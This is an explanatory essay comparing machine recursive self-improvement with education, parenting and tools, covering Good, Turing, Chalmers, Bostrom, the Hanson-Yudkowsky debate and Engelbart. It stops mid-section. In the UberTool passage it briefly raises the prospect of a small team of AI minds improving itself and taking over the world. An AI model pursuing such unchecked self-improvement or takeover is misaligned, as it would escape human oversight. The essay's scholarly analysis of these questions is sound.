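# Intelligence explosion and human augmentation: whether machine self-improvement differs from education, parenting and tools

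## What the intelligence explosion argument says, and what human augmentation means

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability in which each improvement helps produce the next. The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument for one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine clever enough to design better machines would set off a rise that left human intelligence far behind. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, meaning that a system's gains make it, or its successors, better at producing further gains.

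Human augmentation is the general name for the ways people raise their own abilities, including schooling, careful parenting, writing, calculators, computers and better ways of working together. It builds on itself at least a little, since educated people teach the next generation and invent new tools. Some critics of the explosion argument therefore see nothing new in a machine that helps to build its successor. They say civilisation has worked this way for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. Defenders answer that education has never changed the brain's design.

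In 1965, Good found it curious that people outside science fiction so rarely raised the idea of an intelligence explosion. More people now discuss it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists four companies in the field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, urges policymakers to prepare for one.

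### Good's argument, step by step

Good got through the argument in two sentences. At full length it has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and the design step would repeat.
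5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good's two sentences don't state the repetition in step 4, though he writes in his introduction that ultraintelligent machines will design all later ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it explicitly, with one AI system creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. The paper counts both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system as recursive self-improvement. That seems sensible, but it means the word "self" doesn't distinguish machine self-improvement from parenting, because a mother who teaches her daughter to read has also produced a successor who can teach reading.

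The intelligence explosion argument depends almost entirely on the observation that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses humans at intellectual work could also design the next machine. If machine design were not an intellectual activity, a machine could outperform everyone at medicine, law and chess, and the next machine would still have to wait for human engineers.

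Good reasoned that a machine that designs better than people could also design something better than itself. This follows if the machine can improve on its makers' work, because the machine is that work. But Good assumed, without arguing for it, that better designs are within reach and that the difficulty of finding them does not grow faster than the designers' ability. A better design must also be built before it can be used. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

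B. V. Bowden argued on British television in August 1962 that building a machine merely as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought that if engineers could build one at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no data for this guess. It does show the advantage he thought machines had over human reproduction, since parents cannot double a newborn's intelligence by spending twice as much.

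*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), an earlier essay, describes the sequence more concretely. Good wanted engineers to start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then match that of a baby at many times the expense, and then that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. Three years later, he thought it more probable than not that it would happen within the twentieth century. Both dates have passed, which is evidence against his timing but weaker evidence against his premises, because they don't specify when it would happen.

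In 1962, Good wrote that if machine intelligence turned out to have a limit, the main hope of an explosive development would lie with specially bred men and women. So he did not think an intelligence explosion required machines, but he apparently thought it required changing the abilities people are born with. Unlike schooling, breeding changes those abilities.

### Surpassing people, self-improvement and speed

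The argument combines three claims without separating them: that machines will surpass people, that they will improve themselves, and that this will happen fast. Later summaries tend to do the same. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, takes two sentences to go from machines that make themselves smarter to machines "quickly leaving human intelligence far behind". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes each generation of machines creating more intelligent ones in turn.

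Any of the three could be true without the others. Machines might surpass people through continued work by human engineers, without any self-improvement. A fairly limited system might improve itself a little each year and never reach human level. Progress might also be very fast for a while because companies invested heavily in it.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, gives a good reason to distinguish surpassing from self-improving. Suppose people build an AI equal to a human. By assumption, that AI could build another at the same level, but it does not follow that either the AI or the human could keep improving without limit. Hall observes that chimpanzees learn but will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. Humans might be just below the level that unlimited improvement requires, or just above it.

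Hall also distinguishes speed of thought from depth of thought. Extrapolating in 2007 from the growth of computing power, he estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second and take a college course, including homework, in ten minutes. For practical purposes, it would have outpaced people without any change to its code.

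Good gave no growth rate for an intelligence explosion. A note to the 1962 essay explains that "explosive" means far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. Chan and colleagues define the explosion more specifically, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Both definitions compare the pace of progress with the past, and neither specifies a particular growth curve, though people in this debate often use the word "exponential" loosely.

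### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

Each year, linear growth adds the same amount, exponential growth adds the same percentage, and super-exponential growth adds a rising percentage. Every quantity in the table starts at 1.

| Year | Linear: adds 1 a year | Exponential: 3% a year, like a savings account | Exponential: 100% a year | Super-exponential: 100%, then 200%, then 300% and so on |
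|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.06 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.09 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.16 | 32 | 720 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.34 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 |

The savings account grows exponentially and gains about a third in ten years. The linear column grows elevenfold in the same time, and the savings account does not overtake it until year 175. The account has a feedback loop, since interest earns interest, but the interest rate does not rise with the balance. If the bank raised the rate every time the balance went up, the account would belong in the last column.

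The philosopher David Thorstad makes the same point about intelligence instead of money in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). If intelligence grew at 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. That is why most authors who model an explosion assume faster growth, usually hyperbolic (also called singular) growth, which mathematically reaches infinity on a finite date. In the simplest case, a quantity takes a year to double, then six months, then three, and so on, so that it doubles infinitely many times within two years. No real quantity can keep that up. Thorstad objects that an explosion needs very rapid growth to last while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and many things grow rapidly for a time and then slow down.

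Generation time matters as well as the shape of the growth curve. It is the time one round of the feedback loop takes, from one improvement to the next one it makes possible. A process that gains 10 percent per round grows about 140-fold in a year if each round takes a week. If each round takes twenty-five years, roughly the time a child needs to grow up and start teaching children, the process grows only 10 percent in that time. Growth is exponential in both cases, but an observer would call only the first an explosion.

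### Human augmentation

"Human augmentation" could cover anything from spectacles to brain implants, so the term needs a boundary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg offer a useful one in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), which defines its subject as the "amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind" through better information processing inside or outside the head. Their prime example is education. They distinguish "conventional" means, which include education, training and external devices such as computers, from unconventional and mostly experimental ones, which include purpose-made drugs, gene therapy and neural implants.

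The dispute about the intelligence explosion mainly concerns conventional means of augmentation, because they have a long record. It also covers methods of work and how people organise themselves. Bostrom and Sandberg mostly leave these out of their review, though they acknowledge that social organisation has made individual minds vastly more effective.

Bostrom and Sandberg describe much of what children learn at school as "mental software". A pupil who understands multiplication does not have to memorise every product, because a few rules are enough to work them out. Such software can dramatically improve performance within its own domain. It belongs to what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, the stock of learned skills and knowledge. Fluid intelligence, the general capacity to solve problems, is harder to raise. Among tools, Bostrom and Sandberg credit computing and information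 technology with the most dramatic advances so far in people's ability to process information.

Bostrom and Sandberg give evidence that teaching changes the brain itself, which makes it hard to distinguish from engineering on that ground. Learning to read alters how the brain processes language, and they report that conventional methods often produce more permanent neurological changes than drugs do. Animals raised in enriched environments develop nerve cells with more branches and do better on cognitive tests. Researchers cannot easily run the same controlled experiment on children, but Bostrom and Sandberg think similar effects are very likely. In one rat experiment they describe, a cognition-enhancing drug and an enriched environment each improved memory and changed the neural tissue in much the same way, and the two together did no better than one alone.

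So upbringing does physically change the brain, but the next generation doesn't inherit the change. Children of parents who can read still have to be taught to read from the beginning.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) connected the two ideas early. He wanted a machine that could converse as well as a person, and estimated that about sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write an adult mind by hand. He preferred the quicker approach of writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. He assumed that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child, which Hall puts at less than 1 percent of the effort of programming the adult mind directly.

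Turing expected that an experimenter would have to build one child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. This scheme has two loops, one in which a teacher improves a machine and another in which a designer improves the kind of machine being taught. Turing gave both jobs to people, while Good's 1965 argument amounts to giving the designer's job to the machine.

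Good still expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be taught much as a child is. He wanted it to be fluent in ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor just as quickly.

Turing also compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron that enters a pile of less than critical size causes a disturbance that dies down, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a smallish proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical. The modern term for this property is loop gain, which is how much further improvement one unit of improvement yields in the next round. Successive improvements get larger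 if loop gain is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. Turing admitted that the passage was not a convincing argument, and he was right, because he had not measured anyone's loop gain.

### One process or two?

People disagree about whether machine self-improvement and human augmentation are two processes or one process at two speeds. An early version of this question appears in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which distinguishes the accelerating ordinary progress that the mathematician John von Neumann described from the creation of superhuman intellect. The essay treats only the creation of superhuman intellect as essential to the singularity.

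Those who see a difference in kind argue that schooling and tools leave the basic design of the human brain unchanged, while a machine could redesign the system that does the designing. Others hold that people can deliberately make augmentation compound by using better tools and methods to build the next ones. A third group regards civilisation as a self-improving system already, and thinks the fact that it has not exploded is the best available forecast for machines. Some who agree that it is all one process expect the opposite, because they read the long record of human growth as an acceleration that machines would carry further. Sceptics such as Thorstad doubt that growth fast enough for an explosion would last, whichever description is right, because good ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues accept that earlier technologies had feedback loops too, since better chips powered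 better tools for designing chips. They suggest that AI systems may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation they would do themselves.

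## The case that machine self-improvement differs in kind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known argument that machine self-improvement is a new kind of process. He developed it in late 2008 in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion.) Yudkowsky complained that people kept telling him humanity was already improving itself. He agreed that knowledge helps produce more knowledge, but he thought human progress had not improved the most important part, the brain.

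### Yudkowsky's levels

Yudkowsky sorts the work of solving a problem into levels. The lowest is the problem itself, such as building a bridge. The second is knowledge, such as how gravity acts on the bridge, and the third is knowledge about how to gain knowledge, such as mathematics and the experimental method. The fourth is the brain's algorithms, the processes by which nerve cells store a memory or recognise a face. People use these constantly without seeing how they work. The highest level is whatever built the algorithms, which for humans was natural selection.

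Schooling gives students knowledge and, when it is good, teaches them how to learn. A student who learns to check a proof can discover things that none of her teachers knew, so the gains build on one another. But she makes every discovery with learning algorithms that evolution gave her, and nothing she discovers improves them. Yudkowsky's example is Bayes's theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Its discoverer could not install it in his own brain, whereas a program that found a better way of weighing evidence could write it into its own code and then use the new code to look for the next improvement.

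Teaching does physically change the brain. A reader of the blog raised a version of this objection, pointing out that people born blind who read Braille devote more of their brains to their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that the wiring changes but the rules by which the brain rewires itself do not. That is a fair reply, but it makes his claim narrower than "education leaves the brain alone".

Human progress has still sped up. Yudkowsky argues that this is because each discovery leads to others, so results arrive faster and faster even though human brains stay the same. Very rarely, an invention such as science also changes how people search for discoveries, which speeds everything up. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he points out that people got all the benefits of farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve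 the brain's low-level algorithms. An AI could use its gains to do all of these things, so he expects its growth to run "sharply above human growth curves".

Nobody can tell from this history how much the extra link would add, because the link was never there. The ability to edit one's own code also doesn't guarantee much improvement. A compiler translates programs into instructions a computer can run, and a good one also makes them faster. Engineers can run a compiler on its own source code to get a faster compiler, but doing it again gains nothing, because the faster version applies the same optimizations.

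Yudkowsky accepted that a process can stall like this. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of 1 December 2008, he argued that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or explode when applied to itself. Steady growth at a human pace would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought extremely unlikely. One commenter replied that this intuition holds only if nothing else in the process slows it. Yudkowsky asked what could slow it, apart from diminishing returns, and why the AI would not remove that obstacle.

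*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes a constraint on growth that would be hard to remove. Even researchers who exist only as software and think at superhuman speed have to run experiments and wait for the results, and the experiments keep getting larger. This waiting could keep growth moderate without any fine-tuning, so the claim that growth will either flatline or explode seems too strong.

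Hanson replied that a thing can look new or familiar depending on which of its features you emphasise. He said growth had opened new channels for growth before, so the useful question was how closely those cases resembled an AI that redesigns itself. Yudkowsky thought the resemblance was poor, and judged even Douglas Engelbart's plan to use computer tools to build better ones "insufficiently recursive".

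### Chalmers's two conditions

Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion without referring to levels of the brain. His argument for an intelligence explosion rests on two conditions, extendibility and proportionality, and both can be tested on schooling, parenting, tools and machine design.

Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it and the improved method yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary programming qualifies, since programmers can improve almost any program. He thinks machine learning does too, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Biological reproduction, the usual way of making a human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, since having better sex does not produce more intelligent children. But the condition does not simply separate machines from living things, because Chalmers also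 doubts that brain emulation, copying a human brain into a computer in fine detail, is extendible. Once the copy is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent.

The proportionality thesis is the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each designer builds a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 rounds, the newest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next round, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 percent, no matter how many rounds follow.

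Nobody has a scale on which one mind is 10 percent more intelligent than another, so Chalmers restates the argument for any ability that helps to produce more of itself. His example is programming ability. Teaching ability seems to be another, since teachers train teachers.

A teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley noticed the parallel, and Chalmers turned the remark into a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Good's argument has the same form, so anyone who accepts it but rejects the parody has to find a difference in the premises.

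Chalmers doubts that schooling meets either condition, extendibility or proportionality. It is not clear that simply extending teacher training would produce a superteacher. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the limits of the brain would probably bring diminishing returns at some point. Schooling does seem to fail on proportionality, but the doubt about extendibility may be a little harsh, because schools can improve and better schools presumably produce more capable people.

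**Parenting** combines reproduction with upbringing. Chalmers allows that genetic engineering might one day make reproduction extendible, but ordinary parents cannot improve the design of the child they conceive. Upbringing is like schooling. A well-raised daughter may raise her own children better, but an explosion would require each generation to gain at least as much as the one before.

Tools are the hardest case to separate cleanly from machine self-improvement, because one shades gradually into the other. Tools are plainly extendible, and better computers help engineers design better computers. But the person using them stays the same. If a design project takes ten weeks and five of those are human thinking, even infinitely fast tools can't bring it below five weeks. That minimum falls only when tools take over some of the thinking, and a tool that took over all of it would be the machine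 in Good's argument.

Genewein and colleagues face the same problem when they define superintelligence by comparison with people. Better technology and education keep raising what people can do, and in the extreme case people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it. To keep the standard fixed, the definition requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

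**Machine design** easily meets the extendibility condition, but whether it meets the proportionality condition is unknown. Chalmers thinks small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in the systems designed, and he would be surprised if evolution had happened to stop near the maximum possible intelligence. Thorstad and others reply that improvements get harder to find. Chalmers wrote that the prospects for a full intelligence explosion may depend largely on proportionality, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

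He allows that an intelligence explosion could also happen through human enhancement. Genetic, pharmacological, surgical or "even educational" enhancement might produce people who could discover further enhancements, and so on. He would count a person with powerful enough implants or external devices as a greater-than-human artificial intelligence. But he expects a biological core to limit the system's speed and probably its architecture, so he suspects enhancement is "at best a first stage".

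Hanson objected that IQ scores were already rising by about three points a decade and culture was also developing, so humans would reach superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that at that rate, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years. That might make people more intelligent than anyone alive today, but his standard for superintelligence is a gap as large as the one between a person and a mouse. He saw little reason to expect cultural development to close that gap within centuries either. This argument is about speed, and would persuade someone who thought human and machine improvement were the same in kind.

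### Bostrom's formula and the crossover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom puts the speed of improvement into a formula:

*Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. As the system gets better, it can supply more of the effort itself. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement.

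In an invented example, a system starts at level 1. Its engineers supply 10 units of effort a year, and the system supplies as many units as its level. Recalcitrance is 10, so 10 units of effort raise the level by 1. In the first year, the total effort is 11 and the level rises to 2.1. The level is about 9.5 after six years and about 11.4 after seven, so the crossover, when the system begins to supply more effort than its engineers, comes during the seventh year. After twenty years the level is 64, compared with 21 if the engineers had worked alone.

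If recalcitrance rises in step with the level, so that a system twice as good is twice as hard to improve, the crossover takes about thirty years. At that point the level is rising by only 0.2 a year, and the yearly gain keeps falling towards 0.1. Crossing over therefore does not guarantee an explosion, because a system can do most of the work of improving itself and still improve slowly.

Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be a problem for human enhancement. Better diet mainly helps malnourished people, and education probably has diminishing returns too. But his formula alone does not separate machines from people. Only humanity and natural selection have ever improved humanity, so in that sense human civilisation passed its crossover long ago. For machines to behave differently, either their designs must have much lower recalcitrance than brains do, or the effort to improve them must grow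 faster.

### Genetic, memetic and cooperative improvement

Genewein and colleagues offer a more detailed comparison. They divide recursive improvement into three kinds, each with a counterpart in human evolution.

- **Genetic improvement** changes the design. In people the design is in the genes. In an AI system it is in the code and the description of the hardware. The design affects how intelligent the system could become with ideal data and enough computing power, and how efficiently it uses what it gets.
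- **Memetic improvement**, named after the "meme" or unit of culture, works through anything that saves someone thinking later. For people this includes textbooks, proofs and software. AI systems can use all of these, along with their own stored notes and outputs, and developers can train the next model on what the last one produced.
- **Cooperative improvement** comes from specialising and dividing up work. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant scientific text to hand. Specialisation frees resources, and a group can reinvest them in growing and specialising further.

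Schooling is memetic improvement, and so is most of what parents do after a child is born. Yudkowsky's levels of knowledge and of knowledge about learning are also memetic, while his level of brain algorithms corresponds to genetic improvement. Cooperation doesn't clearly fit any of his levels, which describe a single mind.

Genewein and colleagues think people have recently relied on culture and cooperation because human genes change slowly. AI systems have quick and detailed access to their own design, so genetic improvement could matter much more for them than it has for *Homo sapiens*. But the paper describes specialisation among today's AI systems as often superficial, with many copies of one general model working in parallel under different instructions, and it leaves open whether cooperative improvement will matter much for AI.

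On this account people already have two of the three kinds of improvement, and the difference in kind rests on the genetic one.

### Which differences are of kind and which of degree

Genewein and colleagues also list advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow as computers improve. The table adds editable design to their list, and the last column gives a judgement on each item.

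| Claimed difference | People | AI systems | Kind or degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Neurons set the pace | More computing power raises it; current language models take in several books in seconds | Degree |
| Working memory | Small, though notes and files help | Grows with the hardware | Degree |
| Copying | Each learner has to acquire a skill afresh | An operator can copy a system together with everything it has learned | Kind |
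| Sharing experience | Speech, writing and demonstration | Systems of the same design can also pool the raw adjustments that learning makes | Kind, for systems of the same design |
| Changing hardware | A mind stays in its brain | A system can move to a faster computer | Kind |
| Editing the design | Slow, risky and poorly understood | Engineers or AI systems can change the code and try again | Partly degree |

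Even an enormous difference in speed is a difference of degree. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks it would be many levels beyond people, perhaps as far as people are beyond dogs, although by assumption people could do everything it does, given time. The being also could not use all of that speed, because experiments on living things, economies or the weather often have to run in real time.

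Copying has a better claim to be a difference in kind. A surgeon needs many years of training, and training a second surgeon takes just as long. Once an AI system has learned a skill, every copy has it too, without further training, and needs only the computing power to run. Printing made knowledge easy to copy centuries ago, but every reader still has to learn what is in the book. This matters for the feedback loop because an improvement in one research system can reach all of them at once. Still, copying only multiplies an ability that already exists, and a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher may not be able to do what one good researcher can.

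Editable design is not a fully clear-cut difference between machines and humans. Yudkowsky describes brains as "giant masses of undocumented spaghetti code" that doctors can barely read, let alone edit, but that is a practical obstacle. When a reader asked him in 2008 about a person who altered the genes that build the brain, he did not rule it out as a form of recursion. He expected slow returns, because nobody understands well enough how genes affect brains and each round takes eighteen years while the children grow up. He wrote that a whole generation with an average IQ of 140 would be a huge change by human standards, but not an intelligence explosion.

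So even in Yudkowsky's view, people could in principle change the design of the human brain, but they don't understand it well enough to do this well, and human generations are too long for them to do it often. Machine self-improvement differs in kind from schooling, which leaves the brain's design unchanged, but it differs from genetic engineering mainly in speed and ease.

Some differences may favour brains. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation could in principle use less energy. They also cite N. Lawrence's suggestion that people form deep models of the world partly because they can take in and pass on so little information at a time. Machines with faster connections may not need such models, and may never learn to form them.

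### Building successors instead of editing oneself

In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that fully understood its own source code and rewrote it. Today's systems mostly improve differently. According to Genewein and colleagues, developers train a large model on human-made data, refine it in several further stages and then freeze its parameters, the learned numbers that determine what it does. AI systems help with the next model by writing research code, producing or selecting training data, assisting in chip design and searching for better algorithms, but people still take part throughout.

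This change doesn't affect the argument for a difference in kind, which has only ever required that the improved system do the next round of design work, not that it operate on itself. Good wrote about machines that design machines. In Chalmers's argument, each system creates a more intelligent successor. Yudkowsky's 2013 definition covers an AI that writes an entirely new AI, builds a better chip factory or earns money to rent more computers.

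But the change does weaken the argument in two ways. First, building a successor takes longer than editing a program, because someone has to train and test it. Second, a trained model is hard to read. Nobody wrote its parameters by hand, and Yudkowsky's remark about undocumented spaghetti code applies to them nearly as well as to neurons. An AI can try to improve its successor by changing the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training data, but then it has to train the new model and see how it turns out. Turing expected his experimenter to work on child machines in much the same way.

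The remaining difference is that a machine would control how its successor is built and what it learns. No parent or teacher has comparable control. A mother can choose her daughter's books, but she can't enlarge her daughter's memory or have her born knowing everything the mother knows.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, complicates the case further. It played against itself, learned from the games and used the improved version to play the next ones, until it was better than any human at chess, shogi and Go. Its design stayed fixed throughout, so in Yudkowsky's terms the improvement was memetic, meaning that only the program's knowledge changed, as happens in schooling.

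A machine may be able to improve itself rapidly without changing its design. A fixed design may hold it back much less than a fixed brain holds back a pupil, because the machine can practise at great speed and pass everything it learns to the next version. A machine that can rewrite any part of its design still needs some way to tell whether the new design is better. The rules of chess settle who won, but research has no such automatic test, and Genewein and colleagues warn that recursive improvement might stall or degenerate if ways of evaluating new systems don't keep up.

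## Engelbart's plan to make human augmentation feed on itself

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, set out to improve his own ability to make improvements, which most schools and toolmakers don't try to do. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force, he proposed that a small team build computer tools to help people think, use those tools to build better ones, and keep going. He then led a laboratory along these lines for years. Hanson later made this work his test case in the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

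### Person, tools and training as one system

Engelbart began with the point that people almost never solve hard problems with their inborn abilities alone. Someone with normal senses and intelligence who grew up without cars, libraries or telephones could not drive through traffic or request a library book. Culture supplies the rest, in four forms that Engelbart called augmentation means:

- artefacts, which include pencils and computers as well as buildings and cars
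- language, meaning the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols for them
- methodology, the procedures and strategies a person uses to work on a problem
- training, which makes the person skilled enough to use the other three

Engelbart called the whole system H-LAM/T, for a Human using Language, Artefacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. Schooling and upbringing belong to it as much as computers do. *The Augmentation System Framework* (1988) quotes him explaining that children absorb habits from their culture without noticing, learn concepts and language from teachers, and receive tools, methods and forms of organisation, all of which make up "one big system".

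Engelbart thought it was a mistake to improve the parts separately. He illustrated this with an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader attached. When the writer swept the reader over a printed line, the machine typed the line again. Saving even this much retyping changes how a person can write. She can pour out a first draft in any order, assemble the next one from pieces of the last, and keep more elaborate notes because they are easy to update. These new methods then make other tools worth having. In Engelbart's terms, a change at the bottom of the hierarchy of skills spreads upwards, and new skills at the top can use abilities lower down that had been idle.

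Engelbart doubted that native intelligence limited people's effectiveness, and he was not trying to raise it. He saw no particular reason why redesigning the system could not improve effectiveness as much as travel had improved since the days of horses and sailing boats. If he was right, the unchanging brain that Yudkowsky stresses would not matter much for a long time, because people could still gain so much by improving everything around it.

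### Bootstrapping

Engelbart wanted to start with computer programmers. They already used computers, and their work was fairly easy to test, since a program either runs or doesn't. But he chose them mainly because his own researchers would spend much of their time programming, so whatever helped programmers would help the research. He called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. The approach later became known as bootstrapping, from his image of a group lifting itself by its bootstraps.

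Engelbart planned first to let a group of four to six people work freely on getting better at whatever programming their research required. They would build quick, rough improvements and use them to tackle harder ones. If this worked, he would divide the programme in two. One group would keep building tools for the researchers themselves, and a second would turn the results into practical systems for people outside the programme, beginning with other programmers. Those systems would include tools for making more tools, so users could extend them.

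Engelbart thought progress would be obvious without careful measurement. With the new tools, the programmers would write a working program or find the flaws in an existing one faster than before. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, he thought the group should become more scientific. This is a sensible test of whether the tools are useful, but it does not test whether the process feeds on itself, because a tool that sped up programming only once would pass. To show that, the group would have to find that its first tools helped it build the second set sooner or better, and that the second set did the same for the third.

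In 1968, as Hanson recounts, Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text that the web now uses. His team also had a working hypertext publishing system. He is famous mostly for these inventions, though *Historic Firsts*, a page from the institute that carries on his work, says technology was not the main focus of his research. He cared more about raising people's combined ability to solve problems.

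### UberTool

On 12 November 2008, Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, without at first mentioning Engelbart. Tools often help to improve other tools, and sometimes they form a circle in which tool A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A. When the circle is short and the help is strong, all the tools improve quickly for a while, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually die out soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

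UberTool claims to have found a set of tools that will produce a storm of this size. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal or human brains, and that he would distrust the company if it talked about return on investment.

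The next day, Hanson said that Engelbart had come closer to trying it than anyone else he knew of. He acknowledged that Engelbart never claimed his team would take over the world. But Engelbart had recognised very early that computer tools were unusually good at improving one another, foreseen in detail what those tools would look like, and led a skilled team for many years. Hanson asked what odds an observer should have given the team.

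Hanson answered on 15 November that Engelbart had lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team had dispersed. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools". Hanson doubted that a few missing insights were to blame. He thought it would have made little difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and watched a demonstration of modern software, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. He therefore asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to improve itself and take over the world if nobody would expect it of UberTool.

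This challenge is fair even if AI and education are different things. Anyone who predicts that an AI project will get far ahead of the rest of the world has to explain what it would have that Engelbart lacked. If better AI also depends on thousands of small insights from thousands of people, a single project would be held back in the same way.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied on 26 November in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He thought Engelbart had made two mistakes.

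One was to picture every user as another Engelbart. A brilliant designer could accomplish a great deal with a system fitted to every step of his thinking, but software can't make an average user a brilliant designer. Yudkowsky's example was the shutdown menu in Windows Vista. Forty-three people at Microsoft were involved and argued for over a year, but the menu still turned out badly.

Engelbart's other, more important mistake was to overestimate how much of thinking a computer could help with. He was right that cutting and pasting is much better than retyping. But most of the work of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which the brain does by processes the writer can't see. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the work tenfold, as Yudkowsky supposed, then a tool he expected to make writers 20 percent more productive would make them only 2 percent more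 productive. The gain is probably even smaller for invention, since good ideas may come when the inventor is away from the computer.

He compared such tools to the compiler run on its own code, though he allowed that a second pass might gain a little. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20 percent faster, and it uses the extra speed to find a few more improvements. The compiler then does feed on itself, but if each new gain is a fifth of the last (a loop gain of 0.2), the total rises to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, and never passes 25 percent.

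Hanson had objected to a rougher version of this argument a day earlier. Yudkowsky had suggested that a computer might give people a 10 percent advantage, and Hanson asked whether he really believed that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10 percent more productive than one in the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky conceded that computers help far more than that with some tasks, such as difficult calculations, but said the relevant figure was how much of the gain went into making the next tools. He added that some excellent programmers still preferred Emacs, an old text editor, and he doubted that computer science would be terribly far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

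Yudkowsky was right about which quantity matters, but neither he nor Engelbart had measured it, and the 2 percent and 10 percent figures are only illustrations. Yudkowsky also admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper about what Engelbart believed about thought. The mouse suits his argument better than computers in general do, because engineers use computers to design better computer chips, and that feedback loop clearly had some effect.

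### How the unimproved work limits the whole

The arithmetic behind Yudkowsky's second point applies to any project with several steps. Suppose a team needs 50 weeks to build each version of its tools, and the tools help with only five weeks of that work. The other 45 weeks go to deciding what to build, having ideas and finding out what users need.

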